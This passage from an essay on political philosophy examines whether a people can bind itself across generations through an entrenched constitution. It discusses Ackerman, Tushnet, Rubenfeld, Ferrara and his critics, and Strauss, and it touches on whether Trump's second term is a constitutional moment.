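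Ackerman's theory gives the people another way to wake, through movements and national elections. But nobody agreed on this way in advance. He infers it from what happened in the 1860s and 1930s, and the rules that Americans did agree to, in Article V, don't mention it. He also relies on judges to remember what the people decided, because he says they are the only officials with the training and inclination to look back. So his people is less like a sleeping king than like a patient with amnesia, who depends on someone else to tell him what he did. The judges' account may be accurate, but the people has to trust them that the decisions they describe were its own.

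Ackerman speaks of a "conversation between the generations". That phrase suits the case better than the language of one lasting people, but a conversation needs at least two parties, so it does not describe a single agent binding itself.

### Has the people bound itself or its government?

Suppose that a shopkeeper goes abroad and tells her manager not to sell the premises without asking her. This restricts only the manager, since the shopkeeper can still sell whenever she likes. Alexander Hamilton defended judicial review in much this way in *Federalist* 78. He argued that a judge who prefers the Constitution to a statute doesn't set himself above the legislature, because the people is above them both.

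In Ackerman's theory, courts hold politicians to instructions that the people gave and can change. This makes the theory a good defence of judicial review, but a poor example of a people binding itself. He accepts that "no constitutional regime lasts forever", and on his account nothing the people did in 1788, 1868 or 1937 stops it from doing something different later. Hobbes objected that whoever can bind can also release, but this isn't a problem for Ackerman, who wants the people to be able to release itself.

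Ackerman could reply that the people still restrains itself a little, since changing its mind takes a decade of effort. Elster's looser sense of self-binding would cover such a delay if the people had chosen it, but they didn't. Higher lawmaking is slow because millions of people are hard to persuade, and a person who takes weeks to make up his mind hasn't bound himself by doing so.

A defender of entrenchment might be content with this. If the people has bound only its government, living citizens have no reason to complain about the dead, provided they can give the government new instructions. Grewal and Purdy report that early theorists of popular sovereignty, including Rousseau and Paine, relied on the same condition. The defense then depends on whether a living majority can actually give such instructions.

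### How can anyone tell that the people has spoken?

In Law & Liberty's *Civil Rights and Constitutional Moments*, the legal scholar John McGinnis objects that citizens can't make higher law without knowing they are doing so. American schools teach that only Article V can change the Constitution, and Ackerman's idea is so original that voters have almost certainly never heard of it. McGinnis also doubts that a constitutional moment can bind later courts as a constitution does when circumstances change, because an amendment produces a text, while a moment leaves behind statutes and judgments tied to their own circumstances.

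Grewal and Purdy, who are more sympathetic to Ackerman's aims, make a similar complaint. They agree that most voters backed the New Deal, but ask whether those voters were approving economic regulation, regulation of social life generally, or the new federal agencies. Conservatives still dispute whether the New Deal was constitutional, but nobody can now dispute the amendments of the 1860s in the same way.

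Ackerman replies to the complaint about texts that the moderns left plenty of them. The Social Security Act and the Civil Rights Act are as much written law as the Fourteenth Amendment, and he wants lawyers to study them as seriously. Lawyers who look only at formal amendments make Alfarabi's mistake. This answer is good but incomplete, because Congress can repeal the Social Security Act by a simple majority, and some of its clauses are details that nobody would call fundamental. Courts would have to decide which parts express a principle.

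The evidence from the 1930s is mixed on whether voters knew they were choosing constitutional change. The Democratic platform of 1936 promised to seek a "clarifying amendment" if the party couldn't achieve its aims within the Constitution, so attentive voters knew that constitutional change was possible. But Roosevelt said little about the Court during the campaign, and he announced his plan to enlarge it only after he won.

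The criteria do have content, however, because Ackerman has used them to make a prediction. In October 2006 he told an audience at Harvard that the 2004 election had signalled a new constitutional agenda, built around George W. Bush's "war on terror". He warned of a constitutional revolution if the Republicans kept winning Congress and the presidency through 2012. They lost Congress the following month and the White House two years later. So his test can rule a moment out, but it is less useful for ruling one in, since there is no agreed number of victories that turns a programme into higher law.

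### A story told afterwards

In *Constituting We the People* (1997), the constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet thinks Ackerman's project is sounder than many of its details. He takes the aim of constitutional law to be to construct a narrative that makes one people out of many persons and many generations. On this reading, it matters less whether the people of 1868 and 1937 were really one agent, because Americans become one people by telling a connected story about what happened.

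Tushnet values such stories because they tie citizens to others unlike themselves and make them responsible for what their country has done. He wants the stories to include the shameful parts, just as the best family histories admit that a wicked uncle was wicked and belongs to the family, rather than leaving him out or turning him into a lovable rogue. Tushnet says Americans should treat racism as a deep commitment that many of their people held, not as an aberration that everyone secretly knew to be wrong.

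But a story that makes a people can change. Tushnet says that if Americans rejected the New Deal after due consideration, they would become a people "equally self-constituted, but different". He adds that they would be a worse people, partly because someone who abandons her deepest commitments puts her integrity in question. This brings back the difficulty with Aristotle's chorus, because the new people would never have made the commitment it was rejecting.

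Tushnet points out that because Ackerman treats whatever a mobilised people decides as higher law, he can't say that a future people would be wrong to abolish the New Deal, only that it would have to go through the stages. Tushnet suggests instead basing the account on the principles of the Declaration of Independence, such as human equality. These would give Americans a reason to keep the New Deal, but the reason would be that the principles are good.

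Ackerman accepts the consequence. He thought the "war on terror" would end in tragedy if Americans endorsed it, but told his audience that a long enough run of victories would still make it constitutional law. He also agrees that stories matter, and complains that lawyers tell citizens one in which their parents and grandparents are pygmies beside the founders.

### Rubenfeld's charge

Rubenfeld objects that Ackerman still thinks of self-government as the people speaking and the law following what they say. Ackerman's people speaks rarely and at length, but once it stops, citizens are governed by what was said in the past, just as they are under originalism. Rubenfeld thinks a people lives up to its commitments during the long periods when, on Ackerman's account, it is inactive.

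In the Harvard lectures, Ackerman insists that popular sovereignty is a sustained process, not a single moment. That would answer the objection that he relies on one election, but it doesn't fully answer Rubenfeld, because even a twenty-year debate ends, and the resulting law may govern for another seventy years.

Ackerman has a better reply in his contrast between considered and casual decisions. A court that upholds the New Deal against this year's Congress prefers a decision the public thought about to one it hardly noticed, and doesn't prefer the older decision for its age. This is convincing for a decade or two, since many of the people who thought about the New Deal are still voting. But in the overlap model, no adult of 1937 is left by 1997. After that, the court is comparing a decision the living haven't considered with one that other people did.

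Rubenfeld's theory also depends partly on the idea of a sleeping sovereign. Grewal and Purdy argue that it tacitly relies on the people being able to make fundamental law again. Otherwise, nobody could tell a people that is keeping its own commitment from one that has lost its power to act.

### Who was "we"?

The census of 1790 counted nearly 700,000 slaves, about 18 per cent of the population, and none of them had any say in the Constitution. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), Chief Justice Roger Taney concluded that Black Americans, slave or free, had never been part of the people who made the Constitution. Justice Benjamin Curtis pointed out in dissent that free Black men had been entitled to vote in at least five states at the time, so some of them had been among the people who ordained it. Curtis was right about the free voters, but the slaves were still not parties to the founding.

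In his Fourth of July speech of 1852, Frederick Douglass called the founders "your fathers" and the United States "your nation". Thurgood Marshall, the first Black justice of the Supreme Court, also addressed the exclusion of Black Americans in 1987, during the Constitution's bicentennial. He called the government that the framers devised "defective from the start". In his view, the Union survived the Civil War but the Constitution did not, and the Fourteenth Amendment began something new in its place.

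Marshall's account fits Ackerman's theory better than it fits the view that one people has kept its commitments since 1787. If the people can speak again, it can include more members when it does. But the way Congress secured the Fourteenth Amendment is a problem for anyone who calls it the people's act. Ten of the eleven former Confederate states rejected it at first. According to Ackerman, Congress then replaced their governments and refused to readmit them until they ratified. Even states that had ratified had to wait for readmission until three quarters of the states had done so.

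The constitutional lawyer Akhil Reed Amar defends Congress by arguing that a state that denied the vote to a quarter or more of its people because they were Black wasn't a republic, and that the Constitution guarantees every state a republican government. Ackerman replies that this conflicts with the amendment's second section. Under that section, a state that keeps Black men from voting loses seats in the House of Representatives in proportion, which would make no sense if such a state were entitled to no seats at all.

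Ackerman seems right about the law, but whether the South consented depends on who counts as the South. Black people were a majority in South Carolina, but they could not vote for the legislature that rejected the amendment in 1866. They did vote for the one that ratified it in 1868, and most members of its lower house were Black. Federal pressure made ratification less voluntary for the white voters who had previously decided such things, but it also gave a say to the people they had excluded. For most white Southerners the amendment was a rule imposed by others, and for the freed slaves it was closer to a guarantee against their neighbours than a restraint on themselves, so neither group was binding itself as Ulysses did.

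Later moments also excluded people. Women couldn't vote on the amendments of the 1860s, and few Black Southerners could vote in 1936. Rakove reports that Ackerman thinks recent acts of the people should prevail over older ones, because standards of inclusion have risen. The rule is sensible, but it ranks the acts by how democratic they were, and one could do that even if different peoples had performed them.

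### Is the second Trump administration a constitutional moment?

Donald Trump's return to office in 2025 brought Ackerman's theory into everyday political argument. According to emptywheel's *This Is Not a Constitutional Moment* (2026), a blog post by an opponent of the administration, some of Trump's supporters say that Americans are using his presidency to revise the Constitution as they did in the 1930s. The post replies that he has never won a majority of the popular vote, that his party holds Congress narrowly, that polls show most voters oppose his main policies, and that he disowned Project 2025, the plan behind his agenda, during the campaign.

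Trump's methods also differ from those of the New Deal. Reason's *Trump Realized He Can Just Do Things. Who Can Stop Him?* (2026) counts 143 executive orders in his first hundred days and says he signed fewer bills than any first-year president since Eisenhower. One order claimed to end automatic citizenship for some children born in the United States. Ackerman's modern examples rest largely on landmark statutes, which require a president to win over Congress and give voters something definite to judge.

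Supporters could answer that Ackerman describes another route, in which a movement appoints judges who overturn the old law. In 2006 he wrote that *Roe v. Wade*, which protected abortion, was the decision conservatives most wanted to overturn, and the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022 with the votes of three Trump appointees. The movement has therefore changed constitutional law, but the people may not have, since Ackerman also requires repeated victories after open debate, which takes most of a decade.

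Others describe the same events as a breakdown. According to amNewYork's *Has the constitutional order failed?* (2026), Rakove and the former prosecutor Sonia Mittal told a meeting of New York lawyers in January that the country had passed from constitutional crisis to constitutional "failure". On Ackerman's view, a new founding differs from a seizure of power in that the public knowingly endorsed it. Whether officials have broken the rules doesn't settle the question, because he holds that the founders, the Republicans of the 1860s and the New Dealers all did so.

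## Ferrara's theory of generations as co-authors

In Ackerman's theory, ordinary citizens mostly live under higher law that earlier movements made. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave them a larger role in his 2001 essay *Constitutional Democracy*, arguing that every generation can continue the founding, provided its members see themselves as working on the project the founders began.

Habermas was answering Frank Michelman, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, who had pointed out a regress. On the democratic view, laws are legitimate when the people who live under them made them democratically. But a vote is democratic only if earlier laws settled who may take part and protected things like free speech. Those laws must also come from a democratic vote, which needs still earlier laws, and so on. Going along with the first rules, as the members of the village football club did, may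 be enough to make a group agent, but it doesn't make those rules democratic.

Habermas granted that every founding is flawed and thought it a mistake to search the past for a perfect one. Later citizens can supply what was missing by drawing on principles already in the constitution. When Americans gave the vote to people the founders had excluded, they made their procedures more democratic than those of 1788. He called this a self-correcting learning process and expected even opponents of such reforms to come to see them as achievements.

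This kind of learning doesn't require one learner who lives through it all. Chemists have learned a great deal since 1788 because each generation passes on its results. But it does require some way to tell learning from forgetting. Around 1900 many white Americans thought the country was learning from the mistakes of Reconstruction when it let Southern states keep Black men from voting. Habermas and Rubenfeld could both reply that the country was failing by its own standard. That reply works only because nobody had repealed the Reconstruction amendments.

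### Owners in turn or owners together

In *Sovereignty Across Generations* (2023), a central question for the Italian political philosopher Alessandro Ferrara is whether a generation may repeal the standard itself. He builds on the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked in *Political Liberalism* (1993) how citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality can maintain a just and stable society over time.

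Ferrara wrote partly to oppose populism. Favara and Sala (2024) write in *Ferrara's Intergenerational Vision of the Liberal Constitution against Populism* that he thinks populists treat the voters as the whole people, give them full power over the constitution, and won't tolerate other views of the people's interest. In 2019, for example, Italy's president let the prime minister form a new coalition instead of calling an election, and the Northern League accused him of stealing sovereignty.

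Ferrara holds that the people consists of every generation that lives under a constitution, from the founders to those not yet born, and that the electorate is only its living part. A group with a common language and customs becomes a people in the political sense when it accepts a constitution.

Ferrara contrasts two views of how generations share a constitution. On the serial view, which he traces to Jefferson among others, they are like successive owners of a house, each free to knock down walls without asking what the last owner wanted. On the sequential view, which he defends, they own the house and wrote its rules together. Pasquali (2024), in *Potere emendativo, popolo transgenerazionale e agency politica*, quotes his explanation that such a co-owner owes something to the owners before and after.

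In the same passage Ferrara writes that the people across generations "possesses no agency". Only its living members can act. If so, this people can't have bound itself, because it can't act.

Someone must therefore speak for the people. In *The Sequential Texture of Democracy*, a reply to his critics, Ferrara (2024) gives this task to a trustee institution, usually a supreme or constitutional court, which represents every generation and not only the living, as parliament does. A trustee doesn't have to be chosen by the person he looks after, just as a baby doesn't choose its guardian. Ballacci (2025), in *Representing the Future*, objects that Ferrara leaves parliaments only the petty work of bargaining over interests, although they also argue about principles that reach well beyond the next election. Waldron had earlier accused defenders of judicial review of comparing courts at their best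 with legislatures as they are. Ferrara answers similar doubts about judges by comparing them to referees, arguing that bad referees should be replaced with better ones rather than with the players.

Ferrara thinks the serial view has three bad consequences, which Pellegrino (2025) sets out in an article with the same title as Ferrara's book, *Sovereignty Across Generations*. A "wanton republic" overturns its basic institutions with each generation. In an "indistinct republic", the living have no closer political tie to their own predecessors than to anyone else's, so Ferrara fears that they will fall back on ethnic ties to define who they are. In an "undermined republic", one generation restricts the freedom of the next for its own benefit.

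The fear about ethnic ties is the most doubtful. France has had more than a dozen constitutions since 1791, and many of its citizens still identify with the political tradition of 1789. Gosseries (2025), in *Sovereignty across living generations*, defends the serial view and argues that there are reasons other than democratic legitimacy to worry about constant changes of regime. A country that rewrites its constitution every few years may be badly run. The undermined republic is a more serious problem, because in that case one generation wrongs another.

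### The limit on amendment

Ferrara thinks the living may amend the constitution as they see fit, rather than merely carry out the founders' plan, but only within a limit he calls *vertical reciprocity*, meaning fair terms between generations. They may not change the constitutional essentials (the basic structure of government and the basic rights) in any way that would make it less reasonable to imagine other generations, past or future, as willing to live under the result. *Intergenerational Reciprocity and Sequential Democratic Sovereignty* (Ferrara 2025) presents this principle as support for Rawls's view that a constitution's essentials are unamendable even where the text doesn't say so.

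Pasquali explains why he rejects other ways of reaching this result. One is to forbid amendments that conflict with the core of the existing constitution. But that would also protect the core of an unjust constitution, so a country that had entrenched slavery could never lawfully abolish it. Rawls instead thought that the American amendments had brought the Constitution closer to its original promise and that long practice had confirmed its principles, so an amendment that betrayed them would be invalid. Ferrara objects that citizens disagree about what the promise was, and that Rawls assumes history tends towards improvement.

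One could also treat the living as the people's delegate. If the delegate may remake everything, the electorate is the people, as populists claim. If it may only follow instructions, it has no will of its own. Ferrara's co-owner is meant to avoid both problems, since she may pursue her own ideas but has to consider the others who share the property.

It is hard to find out what other generations would accept, since most of their members are dead or unborn. Ferrara requires only that future generations have at least as much freedom as the living to work out their own interests and ideals, and he doesn't try to guess what they will want. Past generations have left a constitution that the living can read. Pellegrino therefore calls their will "thick", because it consists of particular commitments, and the will of future generations "thin".

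### Repealing free speech

Suppose a country's constitution guarantees free speech, and amending it takes two thirds of parliament and a majority in a referendum. After two years of calm debate, parliament passes an amendment allowing the government to close newspapers that insult it, and 70 per cent of voters approve.

On the serial view the amendment is valid, because the living own the constitution and have used the agreed method of changing it. Its opponents can still call it foolish or unjust, or wish the procedure had been slower. If the next generation disagrees, they can change it back, but they would have to campaign in a country where the government can close the newspapers that support them, as in Ferrara's undermined republic.

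On the sequential view, the amendment is invalid because it would leave the next generation less free than this one to argue about how to live. A constitutional court should strike it down even if every voter had approved it, since the living are only some of the owners. The Supreme Court of India has claimed a similar power since 1973, holding that parliament may not use its amending power to destroy the constitution's basic structure, although the text sets no such limit.

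This argument depends entirely on future generations. Including past generations doesn't change its conclusion, and it causes problems in other cases. If the actual wishes of the dead count, then the wishes of many Americans who ratified the Constitution count against abolishing slavery. Ferrara can avoid this by considering only what it would be *reasonable* for them to accept, since nobody can reasonably insist on owning slaves. But once he has corrected their views, it is hard to see what their consent adds to the judgment that slavery is unjust.

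Pasquali reads Ferrara as applying the same test to past and future generations, so that an amendment is illegitimate if it would have left either less free to decide how to live. On that reading, a ban on slavery easily passes. But no amendment can now make the dead less free, so applying the test to past generations doesn't rule out any additional amendments.

### Is there such a people?

Several of Ferrara's critics doubt that the people he describes exists. In his 2024 essay *Whose Constituent Power Is It?*, Marco Santambrogio argues that only individuals are subjects, so the people in whose name constitutions are written is a fiction. He relies on a problem that Condorcet found and the economist Kenneth Arrow later generalised.

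Majority preferences can form a cycle with only three voters and three options. Ann ranks government by a president first, then by a parliament, then by a king. Ben ranks parliament first, then the king, then the president, and Cora ranks the king first, then the president, then parliament. Two of the three prefer a president to a parliament, and two prefer a parliament to a king, but two also prefer a king to a president. Whatever they choose, a majority would rather have something else. Santambrogio concludes that a group can lack the rational preferences that a real subject must have.

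Ferrara replies that if this applied to every group, company boards and churches would be paralysed too. He thinks it applies only to people who vote for whatever pleases them. In his view, members of a real group ask what is best for the whole, and sharing this question coordinates them even when they disagree about the answer. But Ann, Ben and Cora could have arrived at their rankings by sincerely asking which government would be best for everybody. Boards reach decisions largely because they have agendas and a chair, which fits Pettit's view that a group needs a procedure.

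Ferrara also compares a people to a football team. When one player scores, the whole team wins, including the substitutes who never played, and nobody calls this a loose way of speaking. Similarly, he says, we can attribute a constitution to a whole people although a few hundred representatives wrote it. He distinguishes agency, meaning who actually did something, from imputability, meaning who can properly count as having done it.

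But goals count for a team because of the rules of football, which existed before the match. No such rule existed before the founding, though later citizens could supply one by accepting the constitution and teaching their children that "we" made it. The distinction therefore explains how citizens can treat the founding as theirs, but not how the founders could have bound them to do so.

In his most interesting reply, Ferrara imagines a despot who enacts a just constitution and then, with the help of AI and revisionist historians, convinces later generations that a body of citizens enacted it. The constitution works and everyone accepts it. Ferrara thinks we would still hesitate to call the country a legitimate constitutional democracy, because the story of its founding is false. If the people were only a useful fiction, he argues, we couldn't distinguish this country from a real democracy.

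He seems right that the citizens have been wronged. But the story would have been true if real people had elected real delegates and voted on what the delegates produced. Someone who believes only in individuals can accept all of this and still tell a true founding from a faked one.

Michelman, whose regress prompted Habermas's essay, also criticizes Ferrara. In *Political liberalism, dualist democracy and the call to constituent power*, Michelman (2024) asks why anyone should care who set up a regime, or by what authority, if it is fully democratic and morally in order now. Japan's constitution is a good example. American occupation officials drafted it in about a week in February 1946, and a newly elected Japanese parliament then debated and adopted it. Its preamble is written in the name of the Japanese people. Japan did not amend it for the next seventy-five years, and few would say that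 Japanese voters lived under an illegitimate government all that time.

Ferrara could point out that the Japanese, unlike the despot's subjects, have long been able to find out what happened. This is a good reply, but it means that openness about the founding and continued acceptance matter more than who did the founding. Ferrara sees his position as akin to Michelman's. He compares the people to a child's teddy bear, a real object that gets its importance from the child and so is neither simply found nor simply invented. Michelman borrows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between accepting rules from the inside and judging them from the outside. He suggests that people can live freely under law only if they both feel bound to their society's legal project and judge whether free and equal citizens could reasonably accept it. The living can do both whether or not they form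 one agent with the founders.

### What later generations lose

Even if a people of the kind Ferrara describes exists, its living members own only a share of the constitution, and several critics think that share is too small.

Azmanova (2024), in *Introduction*, presents a symposium in which Peter Niesen, Michelman and the legal scholar Steven Winter criticize Ferrara's theory. Niesen (2024), in *Constituent power in political liberalism*, argues that Ferrara allows moderate change but in effect binds every later part of the people. He wonders whether a people defined by its history can bind immigrants with a very different history. An immigrant who takes an oath of citizenship has at least chosen the constitution, which most native citizens never did. But the constitution she chose may include a right to help change it, and she can reasonably ask why commitments from a past that wasn't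 hers should limit her vote.

Ferrara deals with the general complaint in his reply to Pasquali, who thinks his principle takes away too much of the electorate's power to decide for itself. Ferrara had written that later generations without the power to amend would live "in the shadow of the founding one". Pasquali doubts that vertical reciprocity frees them from that shadow, since they must still preserve a plan that others drew up. She adds that a constitution can be stable without any limit on what amendments may contain. People need settled rules to make plans, just as a chess player's defence depends on the bishops not changing how they move mid-game. A slow and difficult amendment procedure meets this need and is compatible with the serial view. It can't guarantee that a good constitution survives, which Pasquali admits is a real loss.

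Ferrara also uses chess in his reply. Traffic laws limit what a driver could do without them, but the rules of chess create the game, so a player can't sensibly complain that they take away the freedom to move the castle diagonally. He thinks constitutional essentials are rules of this second kind. The living don't have to continue their predecessors' constitutional project, and can always make a revolution. But if they want to share that project with their predecessors and successors, they must leave its essentials in place. He calls this a hypothetical imperative, Kant's term for a requirement that applies only to someone who has a certain aim. He also borrows Habermas's image of the generations in one boat, and says that the living may replace some of its planks but must keep others.

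The comparison with chess doesn't settle which planks those are. Until the late fifteenth century the queen could move only one square diagonally. Players then gave it its present powers, which transformed the game, and we still call both versions chess. A rule against closing newspapers also isn't the kind that makes government possible, since many governments manage without one.

More importantly, a hypothetical imperative applies only to people who share its aim. The 70 per cent who voted to let the government close newspapers may not care whether they belong to the same people as the founders. Ferrara can tell them that they are replacing their constitution rather than amending it, and that they can't claim its authority while they do so. This would matter to judges and officials who have sworn to uphold it, but it gives the voters no reason to stop. The better reason to stop is the harm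 to their children, who will need free speech whatever their parents thought of the founders.

Pasquali also points out that the founders had an advantage over everyone else, because they had to consider only the generations after them, while the living must also consider those before. Pellegrino develops this into a charge that founders keep three privileges: only they can legitimately give the people its political identity, only they can make a constitution, and only they are free of the past. He adds that when a later generation changes something fundamental, Ferrara counts the change as the people's will only after subsequent generations have accepted it, so those who make the change can't know whether they acted legitimately. The founders' act was legitimate from the start, provided they followed the view of justice most reasonable for them.

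Pellegrino compares his complaint to Habermas's 1995 objection that in Rawls's theory the founding is over and citizens "cannot reignite the radical democratic embers" in their own lives. Rawls answered that citizens are fully self-governing if they live under a just constitution which they understand, endorse and revise as circumstances require. In his view, people who already live under a just constitution can't found one, and whether a generation can be founders depends on history. Pellegrino thinks this answer may work for Rawls but not for Ferrara, who treats founding as what gives a people its identity and concedes that the electorate is never fully sovereign.

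Ferrara had already answered part of this in his reply to Pasquali. He says that founders, in Michelman's phrase, act "always under law", because in writing a constitution they interpret deeper commitments that their community already has, and they can do it well or badly. This makes their position more like that of their successors. But the framers at Philadelphia in 1787 did not have to convince a court that their draft was faithful to an unwritten tradition, whereas in Ferrara's theory a court can strike down what later generations decide.

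Pellegrino would remove the privileges by changing the rule. Under his version, each generation may make any constitutional change, even a complete change of regime, as long as every other generation keeps an equal capacity for political action. He calls this a serial view with reciprocity added. His rule blocks the amendment about newspapers as firmly as Ferrara's does, because that amendment would hamper the next generation's political action.

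The two rules differ on changes that leave later generations just as free. The Italian constitution forbids any amendment of the country's republican form, which voters chose in 1946 by about 54 per cent to 46. Suppose 90 per cent of Italians now wanted a ceremonial king like Sweden's. They would lose only an indirect say in choosing the head of state, and their children could still vote, speak and organise to restore the republic. Pellegrino's rule would probably allow the change if the children could reverse it. Under Ferrara's rule, the clause is one of the essentials that the constitution explicitly puts beyond amendment, so the living would have to break with the constitution to get their king.

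Pellegrino's answer seems better here. Ferrara could say that being a republic is part of what makes the Italians the people they are, but the 90 per cent have come to disagree. Michigan's regular vote on a convention gives its citizens a lawful way to start again, within limits set by federal law. It is hard to see why Italians should need a revolution to replace their president with a king.

### One agent or several?

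Elisabetta Galeotti, an Italian political philosopher, discusses Ferrara's distinction between the people and the electorate in *Sovranità generazionale vs. Costituzione permanente* (2024). In his reply, Ferrara reports her proposal that the people should consist of the generations alive at the same time, which would include children and grandparents but exclude the distant dead. He finds this span too short because a political identity must last longer than the time from great-grandfather to great-grandchild, and the oldest democracies are in their third century. But he concedes that in applying vertical reciprocity we need look forward only as far as our grandchildren, while still counting every generation back to the founders.

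The concession creates an asymmetry between a people's past and future generations. The living can harm generations after their grandchildren, for instance by abolishing elections for good, but can no longer do anything to the founders. If a constitution's limits exist for the sake of other generations, those in the distant future have a stronger claim to attention than those in the distant past.

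Ferrara insists that the people is real and not just a name for a series of generations, but co-authorship doesn't require one lasting agent. Guillaume de Lorris began the *Romance of the Rose*, a long French poem, in about 1230 and left it unfinished. Some forty years later Jean de Meun added roughly four times as many lines. The two never worked together, yet readers have treated the poem as one work ever since. To finish that poem, Jean had to keep the dreamer and the rose, but he hadn't promised Guillaume to finish it, and he could have written a different one.

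Reciprocity requires more than one party. Two sisters who inherit a house owe each other fair terms, but a woman who owns a house alone can't treat herself unfairly by repainting it. So if the people were a single agent, its living members could release it from an old rule, as the Russian nobleman could release his wife from her promise, and vertical reciprocity would not apply. Ferrara's limit makes sense because the generations are distinct and one can wrong another. This makes his theory an alternative to the defence of entrenchment as self-binding.

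The duty is harder to explain when the other party is dead. Gentile (2025), in *Sovranità intergenerazionale*, questions whether vertical reciprocity fits Rawls's idea of reciprocity. Ferrara says that the living can reciprocate by fulfilling a promise their predecessors may have counted on, as families carry out the wishes of parents who have died. Most of us think a daughter should respect her mother's wish to have her ashes scattered at sea. But if the mother wished that her grandson would become a priest, he does not wrong her by becoming a dentist. The wishes of the dead seem to count most on matters that concern the dead, and a constitution mainly concerns the people who live under it.

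A weaker kind of unity than that of a single agent is still useful. To know which generations share a constitution, we need to know that it is the same constitution and that each generation took it over from the last. An Italian voter can then know whose project she has joined, but this doesn't make her the author of what the assembly of 1947 decided. What she owes later Italians also doesn't depend on her being one agent with them. If she helped repeal their right to free speech, she couldn't excuse herself by saying that the Italian people had only released itself from a promise.

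## Reasons for keeping inherited law without a collective self

If the sceptics are right, no lasting people both made the constitution and now lives under it. Other people made it, so their act can't oblige the living in the way that Ulysses' own order obliged him to stay tied to the mast. But people often have good reasons to follow rules that others made. A French driver in Britain has good reason to keep left, although French voters had no say in that rule.

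A reason to follow a rule while it is in force may not be a reason to make it hard to repeal. The driver from Lyon should keep left in Britain today, but Parliament could change the rule tomorrow by a simple majority. To tell the two kinds of reason apart, we can ask whether the reason would still hold if most citizens, after a long debate, wanted the rule gone.

### An old text as common ground

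In *Common Law, Common Ground, and Jefferson's Principle* (2003), the constitutional lawyer David Strauss begins with Jefferson's question of why the dead should bind the living. Americans wouldn't let even the wisest foreigners rule them from the other side of the world, and Strauss thinks the framers' time is more distant than that in every respect that matters. One common reply is that the founders were the sovereign and their orders still stand, but Strauss thinks this ignores the question. Another is that Americans owe fidelity to earlier generations because they all belong to one community over time, a view he attributes to Rubenfeld and Ackerman. He objects that relatively few living Americans descend from the people who took part in the great constitutional decisions, so this reply asks most of them to defer to "someone else's ancestors". In his view, they may choose to see themselves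 as part of that tradition, but nobody should tell them they must.

Part of his own answer is that Americans often don't follow the framers. Judges built up the modern law of free speech case by case, and lawyers learn it from the cases. Following precedent makes sense because one person can work out little alone, and earlier decisions preserve the results of trial and error.

When officials do follow the text exactly, Strauss thinks they do so because it gives them common ground. Citizens disagree about how long a president should serve, but most would rather accept a length they don't like than fight about it every few years, and the Constitution already sets one. Game theorists call such a solution a focal point. In their standard example, one partner wants to go to the ballet and the other to a boxing match, but both care more about going together. If a custom makes one choice stand out,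 both have a reason to follow it, no matter who started it.

Strauss compares keeping inherited law to the way Europeans took up Roman law in the late Middle Ages. The Romans had no claim on these Europeans' obedience, and Roman law was probably not the best law the Europeans could have devised, but it was coherent and available. He adds that someone who relies on others to follow the text when it suits her, and ignores it when it doesn't, takes unfair advantage of them. On this account, she owes her compliance to her living fellow citizens, not to the dead.

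This also explains why the words can matter more than what the drafters meant. The Sixth Amendment gives a defendant the right to "the Assistance of Counsel", which almost certainly meant that the government couldn't stop him from hiring a lawyer. Since *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the government has had to provide a lawyer in serious cases if he can't afford one. Strauss thinks it is little more than a coincidence that the same words fit both rules, but a court that can point to them keeps the text usable as common ground. On his view judges only have to respect the wording, while Rubenfeld requires them to carry on a commitment that earlier citizens made.

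Strauss limits his own argument: people should keep an inherited solution, roughly, only while the harm of unsettling it outweighs the benefit of changing it. He also thinks a majority's command weakens with age. He imagines a new amendment that allows "voluntary" prayer in state schools and that everyone understands as overturning the Supreme Court's ban on teacher-led devotions. Judges who used the word "voluntary" to keep the ban would be acting in bad faith. A few decades later, though, they could conclude from experience that no teacher-led prayer is really voluntary. He prefers this gradual weakening to Jefferson's expiry date for laws, partly because an even older law takes the place of one that expires. If the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lapsed, Americans would be back under the rules of 1963, which suit them much less.

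The argument gives a judge or a president a strong reason not to depart from the text on her own authority, but it gives much less reason to make the text hard to amend. In 1963 the Swedish parliament decided that drivers should move from the left side of the road to the right, and they switched early one Sunday in September 1967. Few rules depend more on everyone following them, yet an ordinary law was enough to change this one because it gave all drivers the same new rule at the same moment. A convention needs a clear procedure for changing it, but the procedure needn't be difficult.

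Unlike traffic rules, rules about political office are ones that people in power gain by rewriting. If a bare majority in Congress could alter the president's term, parties would fight over it at every election, and the text would no longer settle how long a president serves. This is close to Holmes's argument that fixed procedures enable a people to act, and it is a good reason to keep a few ground rules out of officeholders' hands. But requiring a simple-majority referendum to change those rules would also keep them out of officeholders' hands.

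Common ground can also favour one side for a long time. If the couple go to the boxing every Saturday because they always have, both may be better off than they would be apart, but the one who loves ballet has a stronger complaint each year.

### Accepting what one could reject

Strauss's argument gives the living a reason to use an old text, but it doesn't settle whether they are governing themselves when they do. The legal scholar Steven Winter (2024), one of Ferrara's critics, starts from the twentieth-century political philosopher Hannah Arendt's claim that sovereignty contradicts the human condition. She meant that nobody can fully control their own affairs, because they live among other people who also act. Winter thinks that, in any case, generations can't share sovereignty. The living lack it to exactly the extent that their predecessors' decisions bind them, and saying that they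 share in the sovereignty of a people that includes the dead doesn't change that.

Winter appeals instead to recognition, an act of imagination by which people extend their sympathy to those who came before them and those who will come after. A generation recognises its successors by leaving them the best system it can and trusting them with the freedom it had itself. Its successors may then accept the laws it left, but Winter argues that in doing so they also affirm their own right "to alter, amend, or abolish" them, and that they come close to freedom only when they affirm the old choices freely.

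Keeping something seems to show acceptance only to the extent that one could have given it up. A man who can't move out of his flat hasn't chosen it by staying there. Michigan's voters go some way towards affirming their constitution when they reject a convention that a bare majority could call. Americans who have lived all their lives under Article V have affirmed the federal Constitution much less by failing to amend it, because amending it is much harder.

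Winter's principle therefore supports using old law until the living object, and counts against entrenching most clauses. It allows an exception for clauses that protect the power to change the law and whatever citizens need in order to use that power. A generation free to abolish anything might abolish elections or let the government close newspapers, which would deny its successors the freedom it had just used. Anyone who accepts the principle has a reason to prevent this, even when a majority supports it.

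It is less clear how large a majority should be needed to change the rest. If each generation should have the same freedom as the one before, then perhaps the constitution should be no harder to change than it was to adopt. The framers required nine of the thirteen states, or 69 per cent, to adopt it, while Article V requires 75 per cent to amend it, which is a fairly small difference. But the framers had also set aside a rule that required all thirteen states to agree, and a generation with the same freedom could set aside Article V.

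### Commitments that nobody chose

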